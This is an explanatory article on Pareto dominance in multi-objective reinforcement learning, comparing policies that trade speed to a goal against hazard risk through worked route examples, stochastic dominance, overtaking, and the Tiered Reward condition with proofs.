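# Pareto dominance between policies in multi-objective reinforcement learning: reaching goals sooner and avoiding hazards

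## What is being compared when an agent can be fast or safe?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. Multi-objective reinforcement learning covers tasks with several conflicting measures of success. Speed and safety can conflict because an agent can often reach its goal sooner if it accepts a higher risk of an accident that it cannot undo. Pareto dominance, a concept from economics, is the usual way to compare behaviours on several measures. One behaviour Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Applying this definition requires first choosing the measures, and that choice matters a good deal for speed and safety.

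Suppose an agent can take four routes from a starting point to a goal, and an agent that hits a hazard stays there. On the shortcut, the agent hits the hazard at step 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise reaches the goal at step 2. On the middle route, it hits the hazard at step 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches the goal at step 5. The detour avoids the hazard and reaches the goal at step 6. The slow route has the same risk as the middle route, but an agent that survives reaches the goal at step 6. G(t) is the probability that the agent has reached the goal by step t, and H(t) is the probability that it has hit the hazard by then.

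| Route | Probability | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | G(t) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | H(t) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Middle route | G(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | H(t) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Detour | G(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | H(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow route | G(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
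| | H(t) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An agent has no reason to take the slow route, since the detour is just as quick and carries no risk. Which of the other three is best depends on the deadline. Only the shortcut can succeed by step 4. The middle route is the most likely to succeed by step 5, and the detour is certain to reach the goal by step 6.

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, study tasks in which every state is a goal, an obstacle or neither. They point out that when outcomes are certain, all behaviours fall into one order: reaching a goal beats hitting an obstacle, an earlier goal beats a later one, and a later obstacle beats an earlier one. When outcomes are uncertain, this order is no longer enough, because the task itself does not settle whether a 5% better chance of the goal is worth an 8% higher chance of the obstacle, or whether a 50% gain in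 the probability of success is worth a journey that takes 20% longer on average.

### The task as a decision process

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. It also has a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function that assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor, γ. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

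The states in the example are the starting point, the places along each route, the goal and the hazard. The agent's only real choice is which route to take at the start. If it takes the shortcut, it moves to the hazard with probability 0.2 and to a place one step short of the goal with probability 0.8. The goal and the hazard are absorbing states, which means that an agent that enters one never leaves it. In this example, it also receives no further reward there.

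A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it involves no randomness. Each of the four routes corresponds to a stationary, deterministic policy. A policy that picks a route at random at the starting point is also stationary, but it is stochastic.

Rewards arrive at different times, and the return of a run adds them up with a penalty for delay:

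r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at step 1, r₂ the reward at step 2, and so on, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Lowering γ reduces the weight of later rewards, from nearly full weight when γ is close to 1 to almost none when it is close to 0. At γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 at step 2 contributes 0.8 to the return, and the same reward at step 6 contributes about 0.33. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the runs it might produce.

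Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. The shortcut is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the detour 0.33, so an agent that maximises reward takes the shortcut. With a single reward, any two policies can be compared because the value of each is a single number. A single reward also simplifies the search for a best policy, since a single-objective process with discounted, additive rewards always has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*).

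### Two rewards and a partial order

The single reward above treats the hazard as nothing worse than a failure to arrive. A designer who minds the accident for its own sake can score it separately. A multi-objective Markov decision process does this by replacing the reward number with a vector, one entry per objective. This is the crucial difference from the ordinary process, according to Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*. The value of a policy becomes a vector too. With a reward of 1 for entering the goal, a separate reward of −1 for entering the hazard, and γ = 0.8, the routes have these values:

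| Route | Goal | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| Middle route | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Detour | 0.33 | 0 |
| Slow route | 0.29 | −0.10 |

Return vectors, unlike single numbers, cannot always be ranked. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives the returns (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0) as a case with "no clear winner", because each vector in the list is higher than the one before it on the first objective and lower on the second. A fourth vector, (4, 4), would be clearly worse than (5, 5), which is higher on both objectives. Policy A Pareto-dominates policy B if Vᵢ(A) ≥ Vᵢ(B) for every objective i and Vⱼ(A) > Vⱼ(B) for at least one objective j. Neither (0, 10) nor (10, 0) dominates (4, 4), but (5, 5) does, and one dominating vector is enough to rule it out.

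Pareto dominance is a partial order, so it ranks some pairs of vectors and leaves others incomparable. Two incomparable vectors are not the same as two equally good ones, because a person may strongly prefer one of (0, 10) and (10, 0), though the vectors alone don't justify that preference.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it. It is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other policy is strictly better on every objective. The two notions are easy to confuse when policies tie on an objective. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, illustrate the difference with a choice among five actions. One yields (0.8, 0.7) and another (0.8, 0.2). The second action is inferior, yet it is weakly optimal because no action scores above 0.8 on the first objective. Without the detour, the slow route would also be weakly optimal but not Pareto-optimal, because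 the middle route arrives sooner but ties with it on the hazard.

The Pareto front is the set of value vectors that the Pareto-optimal policies attain. Roijers and colleagues use the name for the policies themselves, whereas Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, call the policies the Pareto set and their values the front. Separate names are useful because several policies can share one vector. For the four routes at γ = 0.8, the front consists of the vectors of the shortcut, the middle route and the detour.

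### Turning the vector back into a number

An agent can follow only one policy at a time, so somebody has to choose from the front. Scalarisation makes the choice mechanical by using a function to convert each value vector into a single number. The most common version, linear scalarisation, multiplies each entry by a positive weight and adds the results, with the weights summing to 1. Equal weights on goal and hazard give the shortcut 0.22, the detour 0.16 and the middle route 0.13. If the weight on the goal drops to 0.3 and the weight on the hazard rises to 0.7, the detour scores 0.10, the shortcut 0.05 and the middle route 0.04. Any two policies can now be ranked unless they tie, and a dominated policy always scores below any policy that dominates it. The middle route scores below both its undominated rivals under either pair of weights, which suggests that a weighted sum can pass over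 an undominated policy.

The designer has to choose the weights that produce the complete ranking. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, warn that this choice heavily influences which solution an algorithm finds. Mone and colleagues add that designers commonly set weights by trial and error, even though a small change can produce drastically different behaviour after retraining.

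Some researchers see no need for the vector. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. Roijers and colleagues reply that converting several objectives into one reward can fail in practice, even where it is possible in principle. The weights may be unknown when the agent has to plan, as for a transport system whose pollution credits change price daily. The people in charge may be unable to state the weights, for example when a new train line would spoil a view. And if the right function is not a weighted sum, the converted problem may lose the additive returns that standard methods depend on, even when everyone agrees on the weights.

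Scalarisation also discards information that people may want later. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. If the agent used one all-purpose value, the owner could learn only that swerving would have lowered it by 3.451 units. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute the estimated risk to the dog, or accept the estimate and disagree about how much that risk matters.

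A function that combines the objectives into one score can be applied to a policy's average outcome, to the outcome of each run, or to the reward at each step, as *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains. If the function is linear, the same policy is best in all three cases. If it is not, the best policy can differ, as in an example from *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). A patient wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable, and measures satisfaction by the product of the two scores. Plan A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, for an average of (0.5, 0.5). Plan B always gives (0.45, 0.45). Plan A dominates on the averages, but every course of plan A has a product of zero, against 0.2025 for plan B, so a patient who will go through the treatment only once should take B.

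### Optimal among which policies?

A policy is Pareto optimal only among the policies the designer chose to compare, and a larger class may contain one that dominates it. Roijers and colleagues cite a 1982 result by D. J. White that a policy undominated by any deterministic stationary policy can still be dominated by a deterministic one whose choice of action in a given state changes over time. This cannot happen with a single additive reward, because the best stationary policy does as well as the best policy of any kind.

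The definition of a Pareto front should therefore state which class of policies is being compared. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines its front relative to all stationary randomised policies. Qiu and colleagues allow either stochastic or deterministic policies, but some of their results hold only for the stochastic class. Allowing stochastic policies widens the class, but the people affected may not accept them. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a random choice of medicine. Similarly, Reymond and colleagues note that the operator of a hydroelectric dam does not want a policy that might drain the reservoir, even if it is optimal. Hayes and colleagues advise deciding which types of policy are allowed before defining what counts as a solution and choosing an algorithm.

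### What the summary numbers leave out

For a task with a goal and a hazard, two figures seem to cover speed and safety: the probability of ever reaching the goal, and the mean time taken by the runs that reach it. The shortcut has a probability of 0.8 and a mean time of 2 steps; the middle route has 0.9 and 5, the detour 1 and 6, and the slow route 0.9 and 6. The middle route and the detour both dominate the slow route, and the other three are incomparable with one another. So far, these two figures give the same result as the full table.

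If the hazard on the middle route strikes at step 4 instead of step 1, the success probability is still 0.9 and the mean time still 5 steps, but H(t) is zero for the first three steps instead of 0.1. Anyone who would rather postpone an accident has a reason to prefer this version, even though the two figures are the same for both. If the hazard stays at step 1 but a quarter of the surviving agents reach the goal at step 2 and the rest at step 6, the mean is again 5 steps. At steps 2 to 4, 22.5% of all runs have succeeded on this altered route and none on the original. By step 5, the altered route is still at 22.5% while the original has reached 90%, so a person with a deadline would care a great deal which of these routes the agent took.

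Discounted values do depend on timing, but only through the single rate that γ sets. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.95 changes the vectors to (0.76, −0.20) for the shortcut, (0.73, −0.10) for the middle route, (0.77, 0) for the detour and (0.70, −0.10) for the slow route. The detour now dominates all the others, so the front shrinks from three points to one. The routes have not changed, and the shortcut still has a 0.8 chance of arriving by step 2, but the higher γ discounts later arrivals so much less that the detour's certainty outweighs its length.

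Röpke and colleagues respond to the treatment problem by comparing whole distributions of outcomes instead of their averages. They use first-order stochastic dominance, under which the better policy is no more likely than the other to end at or below any given level of return. The same approach suits the four routes because G(t) and H(t) contain the full distribution of arrival and accident times. Comparing policies on both curves at every step requires no discount factor or mean, but it leaves more pairs of policies unranked.

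## What does it mean for one policy to be better at every point in time?

The goal and hazard curves settle a comparison outright when one policy is at least as good on both of them at every step. Zhou and colleagues build their definition on this case. Policy A dominates policy B if

Gᴬ(t) ≥ Gᴮ(t) and Hᴬ(t) ≤ Hᴮ(t) for every t,

and the policies differ on at least one curve at some t. Whatever deadline a person has in mind, A is at least as likely as B to have reached the goal by then and no more likely to have hit the hazard. This is ordinary Pareto dominance with a long list of objectives, two for every step.

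The four routes form six pairs, and only two of the pairs have a winner:

| Pair | Probability of having reached the goal | Probability of having hit the hazard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and slow | Middle route ahead at step 5, otherwise equal | Equal | Middle route dominates |
| Detour and slow | Equal to step 5, then detour ahead | Lower on the detour | Detour dominates |
| Shortcut and middle | Shortcut ahead at steps 2 to 4, then middle route | Lower on the middle route | Neither dominates |
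| Shortcut and detour | Shortcut ahead at steps 2 to 5, then detour | Lower on the detour | Neither dominates |
| Shortcut and slow | Shortcut ahead at steps 2 to 5, then slow route | Lower on the slow route | Neither dominates |
| Middle and detour | Middle route ahead at step 5, then detour | Lower on the detour | Neither dominates |

The shortcut, the middle route and the detour are therefore Pareto-optimal among the four. The shortcut doesn't dominate even the slow route, because the slow route is less likely to end in the hazard.

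Zhou and colleagues plot each policy's two curves as a shaded band, with G(t) as the upper edge and −1 + H(t) as the lower edge. A policy's band therefore covers the band of any policy it dominates. The slow route's band runs from −0.9 to 0 through step 5, and from −0.9 to 0.9 from step 6 on. The detour's band covers it, with a lower edge at −1 and an upper edge that rises to 1 at step 6. The shortcut's band rises above both at step 2 but extends down only to −0.8.

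The paper uses these plots on a small grid world from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The agent tries to reach a goal square without first entering lava, and it slips on 20% of its moves. Two crude policies, "always left" and "always right", are incomparable because "always right" has a slightly higher chance of reaching the goal and "always left" has a lower chance of entering the lava. A third policy, R, heads towards the goal from wherever the agent is. Its band covers that of "always right", so R dominates that policy. R does not dominate "always left", which has a lower risk of entering lava, but a fourth policy in the paper does, so "always left" is not Pareto-optimal.

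An undominated policy always exists, but the proof by Zhou and colleagues is incomplete. They argue that one exists because dominance is transitive and the number of policies is finite. The number is finite only for deterministic stationary policies, and their definition of a policy also allows random choices. With random choices, a single state with two actions already gives infinitely many policies, one for each probability of taking the first action. An argument that covers these policies follows from the link between dominance and preferences below.

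### Reaching the goal and being there

Zhou and colleagues define gₜ in two ways, and the choice between them can change which policies dominate. In the text, gₜ is the probability of being in a goal state at step t, and their test adds these probabilities up from step 0 to step t. An agent that reaches the goal stays there, so each gₜ already equals G(t), and the sum is the expected number of steps the agent has spent at the goal. In the proof of their main theorem, gₜ is the probability of reaching the goal in exactly t steps, and these probabilities do add up to G(t). The band plots fit only the proof's definition, since their top half runs from 0 to 1, while the expected time at the goal would keep growing.

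A policy that is never behind on G(t) is never behind on the running total either. The reverse is false, because an early lead stays in the total after the policy has fallen behind. Compare the original middle route with its altered version, on which some agents arrive at step 2 and the rest at step 6:

| Measure | Route | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(t) | Altered | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
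| G(t) | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Running total of G(t) | Altered | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Running total of G(t) | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

If the routes are compared by their running totals, the altered route is ahead at steps 2 to 4 and level from then on, so it would dominate the original. Neither route dominates when G(t) itself is compared, because the original is ahead at step 5. The two versions of the test give the same results for all six pairs of the four unaltered routes.

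Comparing running totals of a probability distribution is a form of second-order stochastic dominance. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, 2022) sets out second-order dominance alongside the first-order version and its extension to several returns at once. Applied to arrival times, the comparison gives the right ranking for people to whom each further step of delay matters no more than the one before. This is true of people who discount at a constant rate. At γ = 0.8, a delay from step 1 to step 2 lowers the value of a reward of 1 by 0.2, while a delay from step 5 to step 6 lowers it by only 0.08. Such people prefer a random arrival time to a certain one with the same mean. For an agent that survives the first step, the altered route is worth 0.45 and the original 0.41, although the mean arrival time is step 5 on both.

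Most people do not seem to have this taste for uncertain dates. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) studies lotteries with a fixed prize and a random payment date. Expected discounted utility implies that people should seek risk in such lotteries, but in an experiment with real incentives almost all the subjects violated this prediction. A dominance test meant to hold for everyone should not depend on a taste for uncertain dates. Comparing G(t) and H(t) date by date makes no assumption about whether people like or dislike such uncertainty.

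### One ranking of all the outcomes

The order that Zhou and colleagues use for certain outcomes becomes a ranking of everything that can happen once runs that never end are placed between the goals and the hazards:

goal at step 1, goal at step 2, goal at step 3, …, never ending, …, hazard at step 3, hazard at step 2, hazard at step 1.

First-order stochastic dominance applies to any ranked list of outcomes, not only to levels of return. Policy A dominates policy B if, for every outcome on the list, A is at least as likely as B to produce that outcome or a better one, and for at least one outcome A is strictly more likely to do so.

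On the list above, the probability of "goal at step t or better" is G(t). "Hazard at step t or better" covers everything except a hazard before step t, so its probability is 1 − H(t − 1). Comparing two policies at every outcome on the list is therefore the same as comparing their G and H curves at every step. The entry for never ending adds no condition, because the probability of that outcome or better follows from the limit of H(t) as t grows.

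Equivalently, A dominates B if we can turn B's probabilities into A's by moving probability only up the list. Moving 0.9 from "goal at step 6" to "goal at step 5" turns the slow route into the middle route. Moving 0.1 from "hazard at step 1" to "goal at step 6" turns the slow route into the detour. Turning the detour into the shortcut requires moving 0.8 up from "goal at step 6" to "goal at step 2", but also 0.2 down to the hazard.

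The relation also has a meaning in terms of preferences. Suppose a person assigns a utility aₜ to reaching the goal at step t, n to never ending, and bₜ to hitting the hazard at step t, with all the values between some fixed limits. The utilities respect the ranking if

a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ a₃ ≥ … ≥ n ≥ … ≥ b₃ ≥ b₂ ≥ b₁,

and they respect it strictly if each outcome has a higher utility than every outcome below it. Policy A dominates policy B exactly when every set of utilities that respects the ranking gives A at least as high an expected utility as B, and one that respects it strictly gives A more.

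For the first half of the proof, start from the lowest utility, b₁. Then add each gap between neighbouring outcomes, multiplied by the probability that the run ends above that gap. Expected utility is

b₁ + Σ (bₜ₊₁ − bₜ)(1 − H(t)) + (n − b∞)(1 − H∞) + (a∞ − n)G∞ + Σ (aₜ − aₜ₊₁)G(t).

The sums run over all steps t = 1, 2, 3, …, and ∞ marks the limit of a quantity as t grows. For the middle route, the formula reduces to 0.9a₅ + 0.1b₁. Every gap is zero or positive, so a higher G(t) or a lower H(t) cannot reduce the total. If the utilities respect the ranking strictly, all the gaps in the two sums are positive, and a difference between the curves at a single step is enough to give A a higher total.

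For the other half, suppose that A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every set of utilities that respects the ranking. One such set assigns 1 to reaching the goal by step t and 0 to everything else, so its expected value is G(t). Another assigns 0 to hitting the hazard by step t and 1 to everything else, so its expected value is 1 − H(t). Therefore, at every step, A's G(t) is at least as high as B's and its H(t) is no higher. If A also has a higher expected utility under a strict set of utilities, the two policies' curves cannot be identical, so A dominates B.

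This result lets us prove that an undominated policy exists. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal and −1 for entering the hazard, with a discount factor between 0 and 1, then a policy that dominates another earns strictly more discounted reward. A single discounted reward always has a best policy, and no policy can dominate it, because a dominating policy would earn more. Zhou and colleagues look for the other reward functions whose best policies are never dominated.

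A policy that dominates another at every date also does at least as well on both discounted rewards, for any γ. The converse does not hold. At γ = 0.95, the detour dominates all three other routes on discounted values, but it dominates only the slow route when the curves are compared at every date.

### What the ranking assumes

Nobody has to say how much better it is to arrive at step 2 than at step 6, or how bad the hazard is. The ranking does, however, make some assumptions with which a reasonable person could disagree:

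- **An earlier arrival is never worse.** A courier who reaches an empty house before the customer gets home is a counterexample.
- **A later accident is never worse.** An aircraft engine that fails on the runway usually does less harm than one that fails an hour into the flight.
- **Never finishing is no worse than an accident, however late.** An operator who pays for every step might prefer a crash in the distant future to an agent that wanders forever.
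- **Nothing else about the run matters.** Two routes that reach the goal at the same step count as equal, even if one uses ten times as much fuel.

The ranking also treats all goals as equally good and all hazards as equally bad. This doesn't matter when there is one goal and one hazard, but a task may have several kinds of accident that its designer cannot rank. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, study rankings that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In their main example, a robot bee pollinates the flowers in a garden. The owner most wants it to start with the tulips and then visit another kind of flower, but has no preference between "tulips only" and "two kinds of flower, starting with another kind".

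Rahmani and colleagues consider three ways to extend first-order dominance to incomplete rankings. The choice among them matters a good deal in an example with four outcomes. Outcome a is the best, d is the worst, and b and c are in between but not ranked against each other. One policy gives b with probability 0.5, c with 0.3 and d with 0.2. Another gives a with probability 0.3, b with 0.2 and d with 0.5.

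The strong order compares the two policies' probabilities for every set of outcomes that includes everything better than each of its members. It does not rank either policy above the other, because the second is more likely to achieve the best outcome (0.3 against 0) and the first is more likely to avoid the worst (0.8 against 0.5). The weak order considers only sets of the form "this outcome or better", and the second policy dominates under it. The weak* order removes one outcome and everything worse, then compares the probabilities of what is left, and the first policy dominates under it. The three orders always agree when any two outcomes can be ranked against each other, so the list of goal and hazard dates avoids this difficulty.

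Rahmani and colleagues also reduce finding an undominated policy to finding a Pareto-optimal one, where each objective is the probability of a relevant set. For the list of goal and hazard dates, these objectives are the values of the two curves.

### Trading speed for safety

People who accept the ranking can still disagree about how much risk it is worth taking to save time. The expected utility of the shortcut minus that of the detour is

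0.8(a₂ − a₆) − 0.2(a₆ − b₁).

The shortcut is better for anyone who thinks arriving four steps sooner is worth more than a quarter of the difference between arriving at step 6 and hitting the hazard at step 1. The middle route is better than the detour only if arriving one step sooner is worth more than a ninth of that difference. The ranking puts the outcomes in order but doesn't include these ratios, so it cannot settle either comparison.

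The same is true of any trade-off between speed and safety, however much of one is given up for the other. If one policy is more likely to have reached the goal by some step, and another is less likely to have hit the hazard by some step, neither dominates. If the shortcut's risk were one in a million instead of 0.2, almost everybody would take it, but it still would not dominate the detour, because a person who didn't mind waiting until step 6 would have no reason to accept even that risk. If the risk were 99.9%, the shortcut would still be Pareto-optimal among the four routes, because it would be the only one with any chance of success by step 4.

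Inaction can also be Pareto-optimal. If the detour were closed and the agent could stay at the starting point forever, no route would dominate staying put, because every remaining route carries some risk. Staying put would then belong to the Pareto set, along with the shortcut and the middle route. A guarantee that a policy is undominated at every date therefore rules out pointless delay and pointless danger, but not recklessness or extreme caution.

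One way to rank more policies is to compare them at a single time step. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) explains that *first-order dominance* can rank any two distributions over two outcomes, but not every pair over three or more. By step 6, every run on the four routes has ended in the goal or the hazard, so all four can be ranked: the detour comes first, the middle and slow routes tie, and the shortcut comes last. At step 5, there is a third outcome, because agents on the detour are still travelling, which is worse than reaching the goal but better than hitting the hazard. The middle route has a 0.9 chance of the goal and a 0.1 chance of the hazard, while the detour is certain to give the outcome in between, so first-order dominance can't rank these two routes even at that single step.

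Li and Guo (2025), in *Reach-avoid semi-Markov decision processes with time-varying obstacles*, maximise one number, the probability of reaching the target by a fixed deadline without first hitting an obstacle. The obstacles can change from one step to the next, as they do for a plane avoiding birds, storm clouds and other aircraft. Any two policies can now be ranked or tied, but the best of the four routes depends on the deadline. This measure also counts a late arrival as no better than a collision. With a deadline of step 4, the middle route and the detour both score zero, although only the middle route carries a risk of an accident.

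### Ahead at every late date

A patient person may have no exact deadline and care only about the long run. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) propose a comparison for this situation in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*. One strategy, their word for a policy, overtakes another if, from some step onward, it is always strictly more likely to have reached the target. When the aim is to avoid a state, it must instead always be strictly less likely to have reached that state. Differences before that step don't count, however large they are.

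This relation can rank pairs of policies that dominance at every step cannot. At step 6, the detour overtakes the other three routes in its chance of having reached the goal, and its risk is the lowest throughout. The middle and slow routes both eventually overtake the shortcut. If two policies have different chances of ever reaching the goal, the one with the higher chance always overtakes the other, so early timing matters only through its effect on those chances.

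However, a policy can dominate another without overtaking it. The middle route is ahead of the slow route only at step 5, and the two are level on both curves from step 6 on. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also define a weak version of overtaking, which allows ties as long as one strategy is strictly ahead at infinitely many dates. Even under that version, neither route overtakes the other.

Some strategies keep exchanging the lead. In an example from the paper, the agent can make attempts that succeed with probability 0, 1/2 or 7/8. The steady strategy always uses the attempt with a probability of 1/2. The cyclic strategy repeats the sequence 0, 7/8, 0. Their probabilities of having succeeded are:

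| Attempts made | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.969 | 0.984 |
| Cyclic | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.984 | 0.984 |

In every group of three attempts, the steady strategy leads after the first, the cyclic strategy leads after the second, and they are level after the third. The chance that all three attempts in a group fail is 1/8 under both strategies, so after k groups each strategy has succeeded with probability 1 − (1/8)ᵏ. The paper gives (7/8)ᵏ, which cannot be right because it would make success less likely with more attempts. Neither strategy gains a lasting lead, so neither overtakes the other.

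In some problems, every strategy has another that overtakes it. Suppose an ordinary attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and the agent can make one special attempt, which succeeds with probability 3/4 but forces it to sit out the next step. The chance that at least one of two ordinary attempts succeeds is also 3/4, so the special attempt gives an advantage for only one step. All strategies without randomisation therefore end up level. A strategy that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to make the special attempt overtakes all of these, because at every step there is some chance that the agent has just made the special attempt. The agent can overtake the coin-tossing strategy by moving a little of the probability of the special attempt from an early step to later ones, and it can overtake any other randomised strategy in the same way.

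Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions:

- If each action can lead to at most one state other than the target, some deterministic stationary strategy exists that no deterministic strategy overtakes, even weakly.
- If, from every starting state, some strategy weakly overtakes all the others, then a stationary strategy exists that no strategy weakly overtakes.
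- If the transition probabilities are "generic", meaning that nature draws them at random from a continuous distribution, one deterministic stationary strategy overtakes every other stationary strategy.

The proof of the generic case depends on how quickly the chance of not yet having reached the target shrinks. Under a stationary strategy, that chance is eventually multiplied by a nearly constant factor at each step, so the strategy with the smallest factor is the most likely to have reached the target in the long run. The paper extends all three results to avoiding a state.

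Two of these conditions exclude many tasks with both a goal and a hazard. An agent that takes the shortcut may end up in the hazard or just short of the goal, so its first action has two possible next states other than the target. In the generic case, every state except the target has some chance of leading to every other state, which rules out a hazard that the agent can never leave.

A strategy that overtakes another may still take longer on average to reach the target. In another example from the paper, action a gives the agent a 0.11 chance of reaching the target at every step. Action b gives it a 0.5 chance at the first step and a 0.1 chance at each later one. Both are certain to succeed eventually, and a overtakes b because 0.11 is more than 0.1. Yet the expected time is about 9.1 steps for a and 6 for b, and a discount factor close to 1 also favours b. Action a becomes the more likely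 to have succeeded only at the 53rd step, when both probabilities are already about 0.998, so its lead never exceeds about 0.2 percentage points. Neither action dominates the other at every date, since b is ahead for the first 52 steps and a from then on.

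## Which reward functions never select a dominated policy?

A reward of 1 for the goal, −1 for the hazard and 0 for every other step never selects a dominated policy, but designers often want other values. A small penalty for each step might make the agent hurry, and a larger penalty for the hazard might make it more careful. Zhou and colleagues work out which values still never select a dominated policy. They call their family of reward functions Tiered Reward, because it groups states into tiers by desirability and the reward depends only on the tier of the agent's current state. The simplest version has three tiers: hazards, goals and background, which covers all other states.

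The agent receives the background reward at every step until it reaches a goal or a hazard. It then receives the goal or hazard reward once, on arrival, and nothing afterwards. No optimal policy is dominated if

hazard reward < background reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward.

The middle quantity, c, is the total discounted reward of an agent that wanders forever. At γ = 0.9, for example, a background reward of −0.1 per step adds up to −1. The condition requires reaching the goal to give more total reward than wandering forever, and wandering forever to give more than hitting the hazard. Designers can easily get this wrong by comparing the three rewards directly, because the agent may receive the background reward many times but the other two only once.

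### What a policy earns

Let g be the goal reward and h the hazard reward. An agent that reaches the goal at step t has already received the background reward t − 1 times, which is worth c(1 − γᵗ⁻¹) in total. The goal reward then adds gγᵗ⁻¹. The same calculation works for the hazard, so the possible payoffs are:

- goal at step t: aₜ = c + (g − c)γᵗ⁻¹
- never ending: c
- hazard at step t: bₜ = c − (c − h)γᵗ⁻¹

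Averaging over all the runs that a policy might produce gives its value:

c + (g − c) · E[γ^(time to goal)] − (c − h) · E[γ^(time to hazard)].

E is the average over all runs. If the agent arrives at the goal or hazard on step t, the time to it is t − 1. A run in which the agent never arrives contributes zero to the average. Each average is the probability of reaching the goal or the hazard, discounted so that later arrivals count for less. For the shortcut at γ = 0.9, the averages are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the goal and 0.2 for the hazard.

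Under the three-tier condition, g − c and c − h are both positive, so the agent gains from a higher discounted chance of the goal and loses from a higher discounted chance of the hazard. For a fixed γ, the three rewards affect which policy is best only through the ratio of c − h to g − c, which is how heavily the hazard counts relative to the goal. This is because adding c to every policy's value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, does not change their order.

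### Why the guarantee holds

Zhou and colleagues begin their proof of Theorem 5.3 with how the payoffs change over time. As t grows, the factor γᵗ⁻¹ shrinks, so the payoff for reaching the goal falls towards c and the payoff for hitting the hazard rises towards c. The payoffs therefore strictly preserve the ranking of outcomes that time-indexed dominance is based on, and any payoffs that do so give a dominating policy the higher expected value.

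The proof shows this directly by expressing the value in terms of G(t) and H(t). The probability of reaching the goal at exactly step t is G(t) − G(t − 1), with G(0) = 0. Summation by parts, the discrete version of integration by parts, turns a sum over these increments into a sum over the curve itself:

Σ aₜ(G(t) − G(t − 1)) = Σ (aₜ − aₜ₊₁)G(t) + cG∞

Σ bₜ(H(t) − H(t − 1)) = −Σ (bₜ₊₁ − bₜ)H(t) + cH∞

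G∞ and H∞ are the probabilities of ever reaching the goal and the hazard. The terms cG∞ and cH∞ are boundary terms, which remain because the payoffs approach c and not zero. Runs that never end add a further c(1 − G∞ − H∞). Adding everything up gives

value = c + Σ (aₜ − aₜ₊₁)G(t) − Σ (bₜ₊₁ − bₜ)H(t).

All the differences in brackets are positive, so a dominating policy has a strictly higher value, and no dominated policy can be optimal.

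The published proof leaves out the runs that never end and the boundary terms. Together these add up to c for every policy, so leaving out both doesn't affect the comparison between two policies. Leaving out only one would have mattered, because G∞ and H∞ can differ between policies.

The condition is also necessary for the guarantee to hold in every task. Suppose g is no higher than c, and the agent can either enter the goal at once or stay where it is forever. Staying is dominated, but it yields at least as much reward. If h is at least as high as c, and the agent can either stay where it is or enter the hazard, entering the hazard yields at least as much reward as staying. In both cases, a dominated policy is optimal, though it may be tied with another.

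The guarantee covers both versions of the dominance test that Zhou and colleagues use. In the formula for the value, the weights on G(t) and H(t) shrink by a factor of γ at each step. A second summation by parts therefore expresses the value in terms of the running totals of the two curves, again with positive weights on the goal and negative weights on the hazard, so a policy that is dominated on running totals cannot be optimal either.

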